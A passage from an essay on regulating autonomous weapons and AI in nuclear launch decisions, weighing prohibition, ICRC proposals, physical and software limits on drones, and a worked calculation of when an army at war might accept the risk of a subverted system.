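The case for prohibition is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose an automatic launch system brings a state a benefit of 10 units in each crisis, while a mistaken nuclear launch would do it a million units of harm. The system is worth having only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 1 in 100,000 per crisis. To support that figure by testing, the state would need about 300,000 trials without a mistaken launch, each as realistic as a nuclear crisis. No state could run that many, and random trials would not represent an enemy who chooses his moment. US law already leans towards prohibition. An act of December 2024 states that the use of AI should not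 compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions.

Others want prohibitions on ordinary battlefields too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, as opposed to a house that has become a target because soldiers moved in. This restriction helps against deception because a tank is always a military object, whereas an enemy can make an ordinary house look like a headquarters with a little radio traffic. The UN human rights office says autonomous weapons that target people could also spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

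The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon before armies use it widely. But inspectors can recognise a laser by looking at it, while a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon overnight. The chair of the expert group tried to address this by recording that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. States then can't exempt a system by citing its designers' intentions, but other states still can't see what its software can do.

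Limits can work even when nobody knows how likely a failure is. The experts' draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Suppose a drone carries two missiles, has fuel for an hour, and operates over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. An intruder who takes full control can still fire only two missiles, and only at targets within an hour's flight.

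Fuel and missiles are good limits because an intruder cannot create more of them. A software limit is only as safe as the software, and an enemy who spoofs satellite signals can lead a drone out of its area if it relies on them to stay inside. Armies also have to consider the whole fleet, because a thousand drones with two missiles each could make 2,000 wrong attacks if they share a hidden flaw. Limits also make drones less useful. A drone that must return after an hour will miss targets that appear in the second hour, and an army losing a war will be tempted to relax the limit just when its enemy has most reason to exploit the change.

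Those who would accept the risk point out that waiting is dangerous too. A drone that needs a radio link is useless once the enemy jams that link, and soldiers die while testing continues. Sofia and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as evidence that updating software quickly can affect battlefield results within months. Russia has told the other CCW members that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems.

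The argument is stronger than it may sound. Say an army has a 50% chance of winning a battle with its old equipment. With a new, hastily tested system it has a 60% chance if the system is sound, but only 20% if the enemy has subverted it. If q is the chance of subversion, its chance of winning with the new system is

60 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 60 − 40q per cent,

which is above 50% as long as q is below 25%. A commander could therefore reasonably use a system that he thinks has a one in five chance of being compromised. Although the figures are invented, they show why an army at war may accept evidence that would appal a peacetime inspector.

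But the calculation treats the battle as one of many that the army can survive losing. A rival with a working backdoor would save it for the most important battle, and by then a system that had performed well would be in use everywhere. Rivals' unwillingness to wait is also a poor reason to skip attack exercises in particular, because fielding a system quickly gives an army an advantage only if the enemy has not already broken into it, and otherwise helps the enemy.
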